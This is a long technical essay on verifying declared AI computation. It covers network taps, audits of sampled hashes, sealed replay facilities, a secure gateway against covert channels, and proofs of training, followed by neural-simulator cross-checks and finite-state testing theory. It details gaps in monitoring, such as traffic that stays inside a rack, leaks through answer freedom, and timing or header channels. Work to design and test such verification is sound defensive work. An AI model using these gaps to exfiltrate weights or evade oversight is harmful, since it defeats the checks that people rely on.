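Take a language model with 80 layers that represents each token by 8,192 numbers of two bytes each. Under tensor parallelism, the forward pass has two all-reduces per layer, so the totals for one token come to

80 × 2 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 2,621,440 bytes

or about 2.6 MB. This counts each total only once. If eight accelerators use the ring version of the all-reduce, each sends 1.75 times the size of the tensor, and together they put about 37 MB on the links for every token.

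The same token takes up about 250 bytes when it leaves the data centre, according to *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026). Most of that is data added around the text. In a common format for streaming answers, "Hello" and its labels take up 228 characters. The internal messages are therefore about 10,000 times as large as the message to the customer.

Cankaya applies the edge figure to a typical unit of 32 servers with 256 GPUs. At the speeds DeepSeek published for its own service, such a unit would generate about 385,000 tokens per second and send 0.77 gigabits per second outside the unit, which a cheap network card can handle. If the unit ran the 80-layer model at that speed, it would produce about 1 TB of all-reduce totals per second. Logging these totals for a full day would take about 87,000 TB, compared with 8 TB for the edge traffic.

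### Whether the edge is enough

Network engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world *north-south* and traffic within it *east-west*. The argument for tapping only the north-south links is that an operator has to send instructions in and get results out. If a verifier can show that declared work produced every outgoing byte, the results of undeclared work did not leave through those links. In the three-node network, a tap at the edge would record (1, 2) going in and 3 coming out. The verifier could then replay the whole network as one node without recording what A and B sent to C. Cankaya writes that perfect capture and screening at the edge would, in theory, make all other taps unnecessary.

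In practice, the edge also carries administrators' commands, file transfers and diagnostics, which are harder to recompute than a model's answers. Even the answers can hide some information if the replay is only approximate. The statistical test of Rinberg and colleagues limits this to about 0.1 bits per token. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that, at this rate, 200,000 GPUs each generating 2,000 tokens per second could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to copy a 1 TB model out of the cluster in under three days. This worst case assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer.

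In the note on taps, Cankaya gives a much lower figure of roughly 100 bits per second for a tightly controlled edge. At that rate, the same model would take about 2,500 years to get out. This figure presumably assumes that exact replay has removed most of the freedom in the answers. Nobody has tested the estimate on real edge traffic, so Cankaya says the most important unknown is how much information could still get past the taps. Even if the estimate is correct, a limit of 100 bits per second would protect a large model much better than a short secret result.

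Internal taps could help because activations and gradients identify the computation that produced them. A gradient depends on every example in its batch, so if a recorded gradient matches a replay, the accelerators almost certainly processed that batch. Taps on the links to storage would record which models the accelerators load, which datasets they read and when they save checkpoints.

A tap misses all traffic that stays below its level. A tap between racks, for example, copies what leaves a rack but not what the accelerators inside it send one another. NVIDIA's NVL72 joins 72 accelerators in one rack with copper cables, and larger versions are coming. Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, and Cankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could finish inside one pod without sending any traffic through a tap on the links between pods.

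A verifier can tap an optical fibre with a piece of glass that diverts some of the light. Copper cable has no equivalent, so a tap on it has to receive the electrical signal, convert it to digital form and send it on. A switch manufacturer could add an output that copies the traffic, or a vendor could add one to its *retimers*, chips that refresh a signal along the cable. Either way, the verifier needs a vendor's cooperation, and Cankaya expects at least a year before production could start. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues also judge that tapping the links of individual chips would be very difficult, and that taps between servers would be easier but less informative.

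All of the 2.6 MB calculated above comes from tensor parallelism, which operators usually keep on the fastest links, inside a server or rack. The messages that identify a computation in most detail are therefore often the hardest to tap. Cankaya expects verifiers to depend more on the edge and on storage as copper racks grow.

### What taps might cost

The following table gives Cankaya's April 2026 estimates of the equipment's up-front cost as a share of the data centre's cost.

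| Links | What the tap would record | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | Everything, as hashes | Under 0.01% |
| Accelerators to storage | Everything, as hashes | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Optical links between units | Random samples | About 0.2% |
| Optical links inside a unit | Random samples | Up to 1.5% |
| Copper links inside a rack | Not settled | No estimate |

The edge estimate has the widest margin. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs would send out about 600 gigabits of answers per second, and Cankaya multiplies this by 100 to allow for other traffic. Handling that traffic would take about 150 FPGAs (chips whose circuits the buyer can configure) at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each. The total is $885,000, about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates xAI's Colossus 1 cost.

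The storage estimate is less consistent. An appendix to the note gives it as 0.6% to 0.75% of the price of a $12 million unit, but the parts listed there total $35,000 to $60,000, or 0.3% to 0.5%, which agrees with the main text. If the storage links have no suitable fibre, replacing transceivers would add about $40,000 per unit.

The links between units have a combined capacity of about 200 terabits per second, which is too much to store or even to hash. Cankaya would put a splitter on every fibre and use an optical switch to connect one fibre at a time, chosen at random, to a processor. This would cost about $25,000 per unit and record around 0.01% of the traffic. The prover could not know in advance which tensors would be in the sample.

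It is uncertain whether the links can tolerate losing this light. A splitter that leaves 90% of the light on the original fibre causes a loss of −10·log₁₀(0.9), or 0.46 decibels, plus a little at the joints. Cankaya calculates that the single-mode fibre common on longer links can tolerate this loss, but the cheaper multimode fibre on short links usually can't. However, measurements from Meta's data centres show that the light on some links is already weak, so losing even half a decibel would cause more failures across a large number of links. Diverting 5% of the light instead of 10% halves the loss but also halves the signal that reaches the tap.

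The engineering firm Amodo Design has written its own report, *Network Tapping for AI Verification: A Technical Assessment*. Cankaya summarises it in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that describes a complete verification system. According to that summary, Amodo compares types of tap mainly by how they affect the light on a link, its reliability and its delay. Cankaya's estimates for internal links depend on these properties, and Amodo is still studying whether passive splitting works at the speeds of modern links. If it doesn't, the 0.2% cost estimate is for an unusable design. The estimate for the edge would still hold, because taps there can receive and resend the signal without slowing the service noticeably.

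### Commit to everything, audit a sample

The taps send the verifier only hashes, because a verifier doesn't need to hold the operator's data and an operator with trade secrets wouldn't agree to hand it over. The system overview describes this procedure.

1. A tap hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends the hash down a fibre that splits in two, so the prover and the verifier receive the same hash at practically the same time. Both note the time and store it.
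2. The prover recomputes the hash from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the data, or whatever it needs to reproduce the data, along with a list of which hashes belong to which request or file.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the prover to account for them.
4. The prover puts the matching data into a sealed facility, along with the conditions needed for exact replay, such as the batch sizes.
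5. Computers in the facility check the data against the hashes, replay the computation and report whether the result matches. They can also check whether the work complied with the rules.

If the prover can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the audit. If the data matches but the replay gives a different result, someone has to find out whether the prover lied or something broke. The overview recommends that both parties agree beforehand on how to investigate, because a bit flipped by a cosmic ray can cause the same mismatch as a false claim.

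Taps should hash the contents of packets but not the headers (the addresses and counters used to deliver a packet), because operators don't normally keep headers and nobody can reproduce a hash of lost data. For internal samples, Cankaya suggests that the tap keep the sampled tensor itself instead of a hash. A prover can't store every activation and gradient, and it could regenerate the sampled tensor only if its replay were exact to the last bit.

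For the edge, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the prover would have to store 1,260 petabytes if 100,000 GPUs ran at full speed for a year and sent each token in its own 200-byte package. That would fit on about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. If the tap hashed every token separately, the verifier would need another 200 petabytes for the hashes.

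Hashing each packet separately would also reveal the answers to the verifier. A model has only about 200,000 possible tokens, so if the rest of the packet is predictable, the verifier can hash every possibility and see which one matches. With one hash for every 100 packets, there are far too many combinations to try, and the verifier has to store only 2 petabytes, but the prover has to replay more work to answer each challenge.

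### What a sample can find

As with Cankaya's emulator, the chance that k random checks include at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)^k, where f is the share of records that are false. For f = 0.1% and k = 3,000, this chance is about 95%. The total number of records doesn't matter if it is much larger than 3,000, so a verifier can audit a year of traffic from a huge data centre with the same number of checks as a day from a small one.

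If one record in 10,000 is false, the verifier needs about 30,000 checks for the same 95% chance of finding a false one. If only one record in a billion is false, 3,000 checks have a three-in-a-million chance of finding it. Even so, sampling can deter a prover that has to keep its cheating secret, since being caught once may harm it more than many successful attempts would help.

The formula covers only recorded work. If accelerators run a computation and none of its messages crosses a tap, the archive has no record of it, so even checking every archived hash would not reveal it.

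Other checks have to cover that gap. One is to compare the declared work with the capacity of the hardware. If replay shows that the declared requests would have kept every accelerator busy, little time was left for anything else. Another is to fill all unused memory with random data and then ask for random pieces of it at short notice, which a machine can't supply if it has overwritten them. According to the system overview, filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives hours. However, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can tell from response time alone whether an answer came from the server's own memory or a neighbour's.

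### Replay in a sealed facility

The computers that replay challenged records have to handle the prover's weights and its customers' conversations, and produce a verdict that the verifier believes. A computer supplied by the prover might report false matches, and one supplied by the verifier might leak secrets. The overview proposes at least three separate systems, built from different parts and software: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. They would sit inside the prover's data centre, cut off from every other network. All would receive the same data, and no verdict would leave the facility unless they agreed.

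Replaying a large model requires powerful accelerators, which are too complicated for anyone to inspect fully. The overview therefore pairs each accelerator with a small, simple computer that one of the parties trusts. This computer gives the accelerator the inputs but not the output the prover claimed. Suppose the prover claims that the three-node network turned (1, 2) into 3. The accelerator receives only (1, 2) and the network, so it can't copy the claimed answer and must calculate its own. The simple computer then compares the two answers, which needs very little code.

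Nuclear inspectors have used a comparable system called CIVET, which analysed measurements of warheads and showed the inspectors only whether each warhead passed. But CIVET only had to process sensor data, while a replay facility would have to run whole language models. A rigged machine could also leak information through the verdicts, one bit at a time, by causing disagreements on purpose, so the parties would have to agree on how many unexplained disagreements to tolerate.

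### The secure gateway

A tap at the edge must also satisfy both the prover and the verifier. Hashes of packet contents don't cover the headers or exactly when each packet leaves, so a prover could send hidden information by slightly varying either. A device supplied by the verifier could leak the prover's secrets in the same way. Cankaya and colleagues designed their Secure Gateway Device to prevent both without a processor that both parties must trust.

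All traffic between the accelerators and the outside world passes through the gateway. An *active warden*, a device that rewrites traffic in transit, replaces every header value the sender could choose. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. Some header values must be unpredictable to keep ordinary connections secure, so the warden needs random numbers. Whoever chose those numbers could hide a message in them.

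The two parties therefore generate the numbers together. Each picks a number and sends the other a commitment to it. After both commitments have arrived, they reveal their numbers. The warden combines the numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If the prover picked 0110 and the verifier picked 1011, the result is 1101. Neither party could steer the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's number. Both can check that the warden used the result by watching the outgoing traffic through a splitter.

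A processor that the verifier trusts then hashes the contents of the packets. The hashes pass through a device that the prover controls, which evens out their timing so that the processor can't use it to signal to the verifier. Splitters let the prover check the hashes that enter this device and let the verifier check that the same hashes come out. The parties still have to trust the splitters, but these contain no electronics and are much easier to inspect than a chip.

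The gateway does not restrict what comes into the data centre, and it can't detect a computation whose results stay inside. It also depends on guards and sensors to ensure that no other cable or radio link leads out of the building. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the freedom in the model's answers is by far the largest remaining channel, so the gateway's value depends on how exact the replay is.

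### Linking taps to zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed facility, because the prover would not have to share its data with anyone else's computer. The obstacle has been the time needed to produce the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving one step of fine-tuning takes 122 to 249 seconds on an A100 for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Existing systems also convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the accelerators ran.

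Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a proof of training that requires less computation and covers the actual floating-point operations. The trainer first publishes hashes of the model's design, the dataset and the initial weights. During training, the accelerators hash six tensors per layer, and taps independently hash the messages between servers. When an auditor challenges a step, the trainer reruns it from saved weights and proves that the resulting values match both sets of hashes and that a random sample of them follows from the agreed calculation. The taps are essential because all the other hashes come from the trainer.

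The proof takes less computation because the prover doesn't repeat the whole calculation inside it. For a matrix product, the auditor selects 4,605 entries and the proof covers only those. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. But a product with 8,192 rows and columns has 67 million entries, and if only one is wrong, the chance of sampling it is about 0.007%. The method is much better at proving that a step was done roughly as declared than at finding an isolated fault.

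For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2% to 10% to a training budget of $100 million. Most of the added cost comes from making training deterministic, and they base that figure on a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. The estimate leaves out tensor parallelism, where existing deterministic settings cut the bandwidth of large all-reduces by 64% to 89%. Saving the weights would take 810 GB per step, so the trainer would keep them for only about the last 100 steps and recreate earlier weights from checkpoints.

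They think a working demonstration could be ready in about 36 months if researchers make progress on 13 open problems. Nobody has yet produced the kind of proof they need for the backward pass of a model with even a million weights, and they say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. It is also unclear how to match the bytes on a cable to the tensors they came from. The taps would miss traffic inside each server, and the scheme doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning.

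### What exists so far

Many of the parts are on sale. The German stock exchange has installed dozens of taps that copy and timestamp trading traffic, and banks and regulators use records from similar devices as evidence. Such devices work at up to 400 gigabits per second. Researchers at Rice University have built an active warden from a programmable network switch. According to the system overview, a warden built directly into the circuits of an FPGA would be harder to tamper with, but nobody has built one yet.

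The complete systems are mostly designs that have not been built. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the hardware for their gateway and tested it only as a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre commonly carries 100 gigabits. The sealed facility, random sampling of optical links, and proofs of training tied to taps are all proposals. Cankaya is an author of the cost estimates, the gateway design and the system overview, so the agreement among them is weak evidence that the approach would work.

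Cankaya and colleagues suggest a small first test with one server running a model, one gateway and one server for replay. They expect the parts to cost less than the engineers' time. The test could show whether replay can account for all the traffic leaving a working server, including the administrators' commands and diagnostics. It would not show whether optical taps can work on the much faster links inside a cluster.

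## What comparing neural simulators spike by spike has shown

The nodes in a simulated brain network are single neurons with explicit equations, and the messages are spikes. Recording every spike takes few computing resources because each has only a sender and a time. Neuroscientists often run the same network on different simulators and compare the results, so they have long experience of checking a complete log against a written rule.

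### The rule for one neuron

Most of these comparisons use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its rule, in the version from *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* (van Albada, Rowley and colleagues, 2018), has two equations:

τ_m dV/dt = −(V − E_L) + R·I

τ_s dI/dt = −I, with a jump in I whenever a spike arrives

V is the neuron's voltage and I its input current. The resting voltage E_L is −65 mV, the resistance R is 40 MΩ, and the time constants τ_m and τ_s are 10 ms and 0.5 ms. When V reaches −50 mV, the neuron sends a spike, and its voltage returns to −65 mV and stays there for 2 ms. The neuron's state therefore consists of V, I and the time left in this pause.

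Simulators advance in small steps of length h. If the current stays constant during a step, the new voltage is

V_new = V_∞ + (V − V_∞)·e^(−h/τ_m), where V_∞ = E_L + R·I

Suppose V is −50.06 mV, I is 0.5 nA and h is 0.1 ms. Then V_∞ is −65 + 20 = −45 mV, and V_new is −45 − 5.06 × 0.99005 = −50.01 mV, just short of the threshold. One more incoming spike of average strength would add 0.0878 nA to the current, raising V_∞ to −41.49 mV and V_new to −49.97 mV, so the neuron would fire.

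Simulators apply this rule in different ways. NEST, a program for conventional computers, solves the two equations together, so the current decays during the step. SpiNNaker, a University of Manchester machine with many small processors, holds the current constant during the step and updates it separately.

### Recording spikes as addresses

Neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells in hardware, usually send spikes in a format called *address-event representation*. When a neuron fires, the chip sends a packet with the neuron's number, or address. The packet needs no time field because the chip sends it when the spike occurs. A recorder on the link adds a time stamp to each packet, and the list of addresses and times is the message log. A computer can replay the log by sending the addresses to the receiving neurons at the recorded times.

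On SpiNNaker, the processor that receives a packet looks up the sender in a table that gives the target neurons and, for each connection, a delay and a 16-bit weight. The packet itself doesn't contain the weight. If neuron B fires at 12.3 ms and the table gives its connection to neuron C a delay of 1.5 ms, C's current jumps at 13.8 ms. A checker who has the spikes also needs this table to replay C.

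The recorder's clock also differs from the model's. Van Albada and colleagues had to run their network at a twentieth of real time, so a step of 0.1 ms took 2 ms. They also staggered the packets within each step to avoid congestion, so the order of arrival at a recorder within a step has no meaning in the model. A checker should therefore convert the time stamps to step numbers. The order within a step doesn't affect the result, because SpiNNaker adds weights in fixed-point format, which works like adding whole numbers.

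SpiNNaker drops a packet if the receiving processor is busy for too long. Before van Albada and colleagues staggered the packets, their simulation lost quite a few. A checker can find such losses by comparing the senders' records with the receivers'.

### An exact test on a fruit fly's wiring

Li tested the simulator brian2-atlas by comparing it with the C++ engine of Brian2, an established simulator. The test used FlyWire, a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain with 139,255 neurons and about 15 million weighted connections. One simulated second produced 3,853,674 spikes, which would take up only about 31 MB at eight bytes each.

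Li compared the sender and time of every spike, the final voltage of every neuron, whether each neuron was in its pause after a spike, and the full voltage history of 16 neurons. The two engines agreed exactly in all 80 measured runs on the same computer. The spikes and voltage histories also agreed between a Linux machine and a Mac, but some final voltages differed by up to 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. A hash of the final voltages would therefore differ between the two machines, even though a hash of the spike log would match.

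Other tests used different models, number formats or inputs:

| Comparison | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FlyWire with inhibitory neurons, split over one, two or four processes, against a reference run | Identical output files | All 33 runs passed |
| 4,096 neurons on a GPU, 32-bit against 32-bit | Identical spikes; final voltages within a small tolerance | Passed |
| The same network, 32-bit against 64-bit | Agreement within a tolerance | Failed |
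| 5,120 neurons with slow synapses, separately generated random inputs | Final state of every synapse within a tolerance | Failed |
| 10,240 neurons of the same kind, identical inputs | Identical spike times; states within a strict tolerance | Passed |

The split runs matched because each process sorts the spikes it receives by the sender's number before adding their effects, which keeps rounding the same. Random numbers also depend on a neuron's number in the whole network rather than on the process that simulates it. In the tests with slow synapses, the two simulators agreed only when they received the same list of input spikes.

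In two further GPU tests, 32-bit results agreed with 64-bit results for one network and disagreed for the other. The network whose results agreed produced no spikes, so that test could not show whether small voltage differences would change the spikes.

The simulator's own developer produced these results. The neurons in the main FlyWire test were all excitatory and had the same parameters, so the test shows that the programs agree, not that they simulate a fly brain realistically. Li also warns that the two engines would still match if the part of Brian2 that translates equations into update steps contained a mistake, because both engines use it.

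A separately written simulator gives a more independent check. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes rebuilding a FlyWire model in another simulator, STACS, and checking its spikes against Brian2's output, which served as the "ground truth". Such a comparison can reveal a translation error in either program, but not a wrong parameter copied from one to the other.

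### Why spike trains diverge

Independent simulators rarely agree exactly. Suppose a neuron spikes at −50 mV, and because of rounding one simulator puts it at −49.9999999 mV and another at −50.0000001 mV. Only the first sends a spike. In the network that van Albada and colleagues simulated, each neuron has about 3,900 outgoing connections on average, so one extra spike slightly changes the voltages of thousands of neurons. Some of them then fire earlier or later, which affects thousands more. The two spike logs soon have little in common, although both simulators follow the equations to within rounding.

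*A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations* describes network activity as often chaotic, meaning that tiny deviations grow rapidly. Simulators also use different algorithms, number formats and random numbers. For these reasons, researchers usually compare distributions, such as the spread of firing rates, rather than individual spike times.

But the divergence depends on feedback, so a checker can avoid it by replaying each neuron on its own logged inputs. Van Albada and colleagues did something similar when they gave single neurons the same input on SpiNNaker and NEST. Their reference was a mode of NEST that computes spike times between steps. With steps of 0.1 ms, the voltages below threshold overlapped almost perfectly. SpiNNaker's spikes came slightly early, and those from ordinary NEST came slightly late because it always rounds a spike time up to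 the next step. Differences in voltage also fade when the input is the same, because a leaky neuron's earlier state affects its voltage less and less over time.

### Comparing SpiNNaker with NEST

For the whole network, van Albada and colleagues had to rely on statistics. The model represents the neurons under one square millimetre of sensory cortex, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million connections. They simulated ten seconds, discarded the first and compared three distributions within each of eight groups of neurons:

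- the neurons' average firing rates;
- the irregularity of each neuron's spikes, measured as the standard deviation of the intervals between them divided by the mean interval;
- the correlations between pairs of neurons, based on spike counts in 2 ms bins.

They measured the difference between distributions with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P·ln(P/Q)

where P is the reference distribution and Q the one under test. It is zero if the two are identical. If half the neurons fire slowly and half quickly in the reference, but the shares are 60% and 40% in the test, D is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02.

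They needed a baseline to interpret this number, so they also ran the reference simulator with different random seeds. Changing the seed alone produced differences about as large as changing both the simulator and the seed. They concluded that SpiNNaker was accurate enough for networks of this type.

That conclusion is reasonable for studying average activity, but the test could miss a small fault. SpiNNaker stored a connection of average excitatory strength, 87.8 pA, as 86.9 or 85.9 pA, which is 1% or 2% too weak. The network statistics did not distinguish the effect of this rounding from ordinary variation between seeds. Since the simulators also used different random connections, their individual spikes could not have matched even with perfect arithmetic.

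### Faults behind the mismatched statistics

Trensch, Gutzen and colleagues (2018) removed that source of variation in *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations*. They compared SpiNNaker with a C program, using a 1,000-neuron network that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich had published. Both versions received the same connections, delays, weights and input. They first ran the C program for five simulated hours with learning turned on, saving the connection weights every hour. They then turned learning off and ran both versions for 60 seconds from each saved state.

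They compared firing rates, irregularity and correlations using the *effect size*, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. At first the rates and correlations clearly disagreed in all five states. The search for the cause revealed several faults in the numerical methods.

One error was in the C program, which served as the reference. Izhikevich's neuron should reset when its voltage v reaches 30, but the program checked v only once per millisecond. By then v could have reached 1,700, and the excess distorted a second variable, which delayed later spikes. Trensch and colleagues had to correct the reference as well as the SpiNNaker version.

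Another fault came from storing a constant. The equation for the voltage is

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

where u is the second variable. SpiNNaker stores such numbers in steps of 1/32,768, so 0.04 became 1,310/32,768, or about 0.039978. With v = −75 and both u and I at zero, the right-hand side should be −10, but SpiNNaker got about −10.12. The voltage therefore rose too slowly and the spikes came late. In a test with constant input, the lag reached about 20 ms after five spikes. Storing the constant more precisely brought one type of neuron very close to an accurate solution.

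Large voltages could also produce numbers beyond SpiNNaker's range, which ends just below 65,536. For example, when v = 1,700, the term 0.04v² is 115,600. SpiNNaker wraps such a number around to a different value, sometimes a negative one, and this caused false bursts of spikes in one test version.

After these corrections, the rates and correlations agreed, but SpiNNaker's spikes were too regular. Trensch and colleagues found the cause only when they compared individual neurons with a separate C program. An error in the new threshold test was delaying every spike by a fixed amount. Once they fixed it, all three distributions agreed closely.

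Even then, both versions delivered spikes in steps of 1 ms, which is coarser than usual. Trensch and colleagues note that their comparison cannot reveal errors caused by this shared choice.

### What matching distributions leaves out

A distribution of firing rates doesn't show which neuron has which rate. If a faulty simulator swapped the spike trains of two neurons in the same group, every distribution in these studies that covered the whole group would stay the same, but both neurons would fail a replay on their logged inputs. Statistical agreement is therefore weak evidence that a particular node followed its specification.

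The choice of statistics matters too. Izhikevich built his network to study groups of neurons that fire in repeating time patterns. When Trensch and colleagues corrected the C program, the number of these groups fell by about 34%. They accepted the change because the network still formed groups and earlier work had found their number to be very sensitive to details of the program. Because of this sensitivity, they did not use the groups to compare the C program with SpiNNaker. Anyone who wants to know how many groups form would need a different test.

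But Gutzen, von Papen and colleagues (2018) argue in *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations* that a network of validated neurons is not necessarily valid as a whole. This is consistent with the proof that conforming nodes make a conforming run, which requires each node to follow its rule exactly. If each neuron follows its rule only approximately, feedback can turn small errors into a different pattern of activity.

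Statistical tests also need an agreed limit on how much difference is acceptable. Li compared three runs of a 4.1-million-neuron network with three runs of a corresponding network on NEST and found a persistent difference in spike irregularity. Li had set no limits in advance and does not claim that the two simulators are equivalent.

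## Whether a recorded run shows that a node implements its specification

Replay checks a node only on the inputs it received, so a node that follows a different rule from the specified one can still pass. Suppose somebody changes B's rule in the three-node network from ReLU(2·x1 − x2) to ReLU(x1 − x2/2). On the inputs (1, 2) both rules give 0, so the two versions of the network produce identical logs. On (3, 2) the original B sends 4 and C outputs 25, while the replacement sends 2 and C outputs 15.

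A node *implements* its specification only if it would also respond correctly to the states and inputs that are missing from the log. A verifier who only asks whether the run on (1, 2) was the specified one can ignore this requirement, because the replacement sent the right message and the argument from conforming nodes to a correct run uses only inputs that occurred. But the requirement matters to anyone who wants to predict what B will do in later runs.

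### How much a log can rule out

Whether a recorded run can show that node B implements its specification depends on what the checker already knows about B. If the checker knows that B computes ReLU(w1·x1 + w2·x2) for some weights, two well-chosen inputs are enough to determine them. B sends 4 on (3, 2) and 3 on (2, 1), so 3·w1 + 2·w2 = 4 and 2·w1 + w2 = 3, and the only solution is w1 = 2 and w2 = −1. B sends 0 on (1, 2), which shows only that w1 + 2·w2 is not positive, and infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. If the checker knows nothing about the form of the rule, even a very long log can't rule out that B breaks its specified rule at a single unlogged input, such as (7.3, 0.4).

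Nodes with memory are harder to test because their response depends on earlier inputs. In 1956 Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a closed machine by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. He proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, a different machine would have given the same results. For example, the other machine could have enough extra states to imitate the first until the experiment ends and then behave differently. But if the experimenter knows an upper limit on the number of states, and the machine can get from any state to any other, a finite experiment can identify its behaviour.

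### Chow's test for machines with few states

Consider a simplified neuron that sends a spike for every second spike it receives. It has two states and the following rule.

| State | No spike arrives (0) | A spike arrives (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Resting | stays resting, sends 0 | becomes primed, sends 0 |
| Primed | stays primed, sends 0 | returns to rest, sends 1 |

A faulty neuron sends its first spike correctly and then never fires again. If the logged inputs are 0, 1, 0, 1, it and a correct neuron both send 0, 0, 0, 1. This log uses all four entries in the table but does not reveal the fault, because the faulty neuron goes wrong only in the state it enters after its spike. Replay would catch the fault if the log contained the neuron's full state after every step. But the log may contain only messages, or only the state variables that the specification mentions.

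*Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) gives a method for finding such faults. The method was meant to test a software design against a correct version described only in prose. The comparison works in either direction, so it can also test a node against its specification. Let n be the number of states in the specification, and m the largest number of states the node might have.

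1. List input sequences that lead from the starting state to every state and then take every transition. For the neuron these are the empty sequence, 0, 1, 10 and 11.
2. Find inputs that tell every two states apart. A single spike does this for the neuron, since a resting neuron answers 0 and a primed one answers 1.
3. Join each sequence from step 1 to each one from step 2. If m is larger than n, also put every possible sequence of up to m − n inputs between them.
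4. Run each joined sequence from the starting state and compare the outputs with the specification.

Chow proved that if a node has at most m states and passes all these tests, it will match the specification on every input sequence, however long. If m is 2, the tests for the neuron reduce to 01, 101 and 111. The faulty neuron passes all three because it has a third state, in which it no longer fires. If m is 3, there are six tests, including 1111, for which the correct neuron outputs 0101 and the faulty one outputs 0100.

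The guarantee therefore depends on m, which somebody has to guess. *Test selection based on finite state model* (1991) states the same condition for this method, which finds every wrong next state only if the number of states in the implementation does not exceed a bound. A node that works for 1,000 messages and then fails needs at least 1,000 states to count them.

Chow applied the method by hand to three designs, assuming each time that m equalled n. A graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs needed about 400 tests, which revealed eight errors. A process-control module with five states and four inputs needed 48 tests, which revealed a subtle error that tests covering every pair of consecutive transitions could have missed. Chow first reduced the third design, for telephone switching, to 11 states and five inputs. The method then gave 135 tests, but Chow checked only a few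 of them.

### Large inputs, weights and code

Each extra state the tester allows for multiplies the number of longest tests by the number of possible inputs. That factor is two for the simplified neuron, but it would be 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, for B if each of its two inputs were a 32-bit number. Trying each pair once, at a billion per second, would take about 585 years. Cankaya could run a GPU's exponential circuit on every possible input only because the circuit takes a single 32-bit number. A node in a language model may receive 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, in which case the number of possible inputs has more than 39,000 digits. Peleska (2008) notes that hardware always has a finite number of states, but too many for this kind of testing to be feasible.

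Random tests can support the weaker conclusion that a node rarely fails on inputs of the kind tested. That may be enough for an engineer, but it is not enough for a verifier who suspects that the prover has built in a response to one secret input, because random tests would almost certainly miss it.

Access to the inside of the node helps much more. Anyone who can read B's weights can see, without a run, that they are 1 and −1/2 instead of the specified 2 and −1. The exception at (7.3, 0.4) would be a visible line in the code. A solver can also prove that two formulas agree on all inputs, as TrainVerify does for execution plans.

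Weights and code describe what a machine should do, so the checker also needs evidence that the machine loaded them and that the chip executes them correctly. A log provides some of this evidence, but only for the inputs it records. To extend the conclusion to other inputs, the checker must rely on general knowledge about chips, such as the fact that the same circuit multiplies all pairs of numbers. This is usually safe, but some defective chips fail only on particular values.

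### Putnam's rock

Philosophers of mind also ask what it takes to implement a specification, because *computationalism* holds that a system has a mind because it implements the right kind of computation, whatever its material. That claim would be empty if everything implemented every computation, and in 1988 Hilary Putnam offered a proof that nearly everything does. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof and then criticises it.

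Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings act on it all the time. We can call all the states it passes through in the first minute s₁, those in the second s₂, and so on up to s₇. If we define "on" as being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "off" as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆, the rock alternates between "on" and "off" just as a two-state machine would. The same method works for any machine that has a finite number of states and takes no inputs.

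The same can be done for a message log. Someone could let the rock's states in the first minute mean "A sends 3 and B sends 0" and those in the second minute mean "C outputs 3". Every entry in the log for (1, 2) would then correspond to something that happened in the rock.

One objection to Putnam is that he invents the mapping afterwards. *Caio Petroncini's Shortform*, a note on an internet forum, points out that a chip's designers fix which voltages count as 0 and 1 before anyone runs a program, and that this mapping stays the same for every program. Fixing the mapping in advance is not enough to exclude false implementations, because a clock is predictable and somebody could write down a mapping for its next seven minutes beforehand. Requiring the same mapping for every program is a better test, because a mapping made for the inputs (1, 2) is useless for (3, 2). This suggests that the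 main problem is the inputs that didn't occur.

### Chalmers on transitions that did not occur

Chalmers makes this the main objection. To implement a machine, a system must be such that *if* it were in a state corresponding to P, it *would* go into one corresponding to P's successor, however it had reached the first state. Putnam's rock matches only a *trace*, the sequence of states in one run, and it fails this test in two ways. If its surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03, it might have ended up in a state outside s₄. And if the machine has states that it didn't enter during those seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

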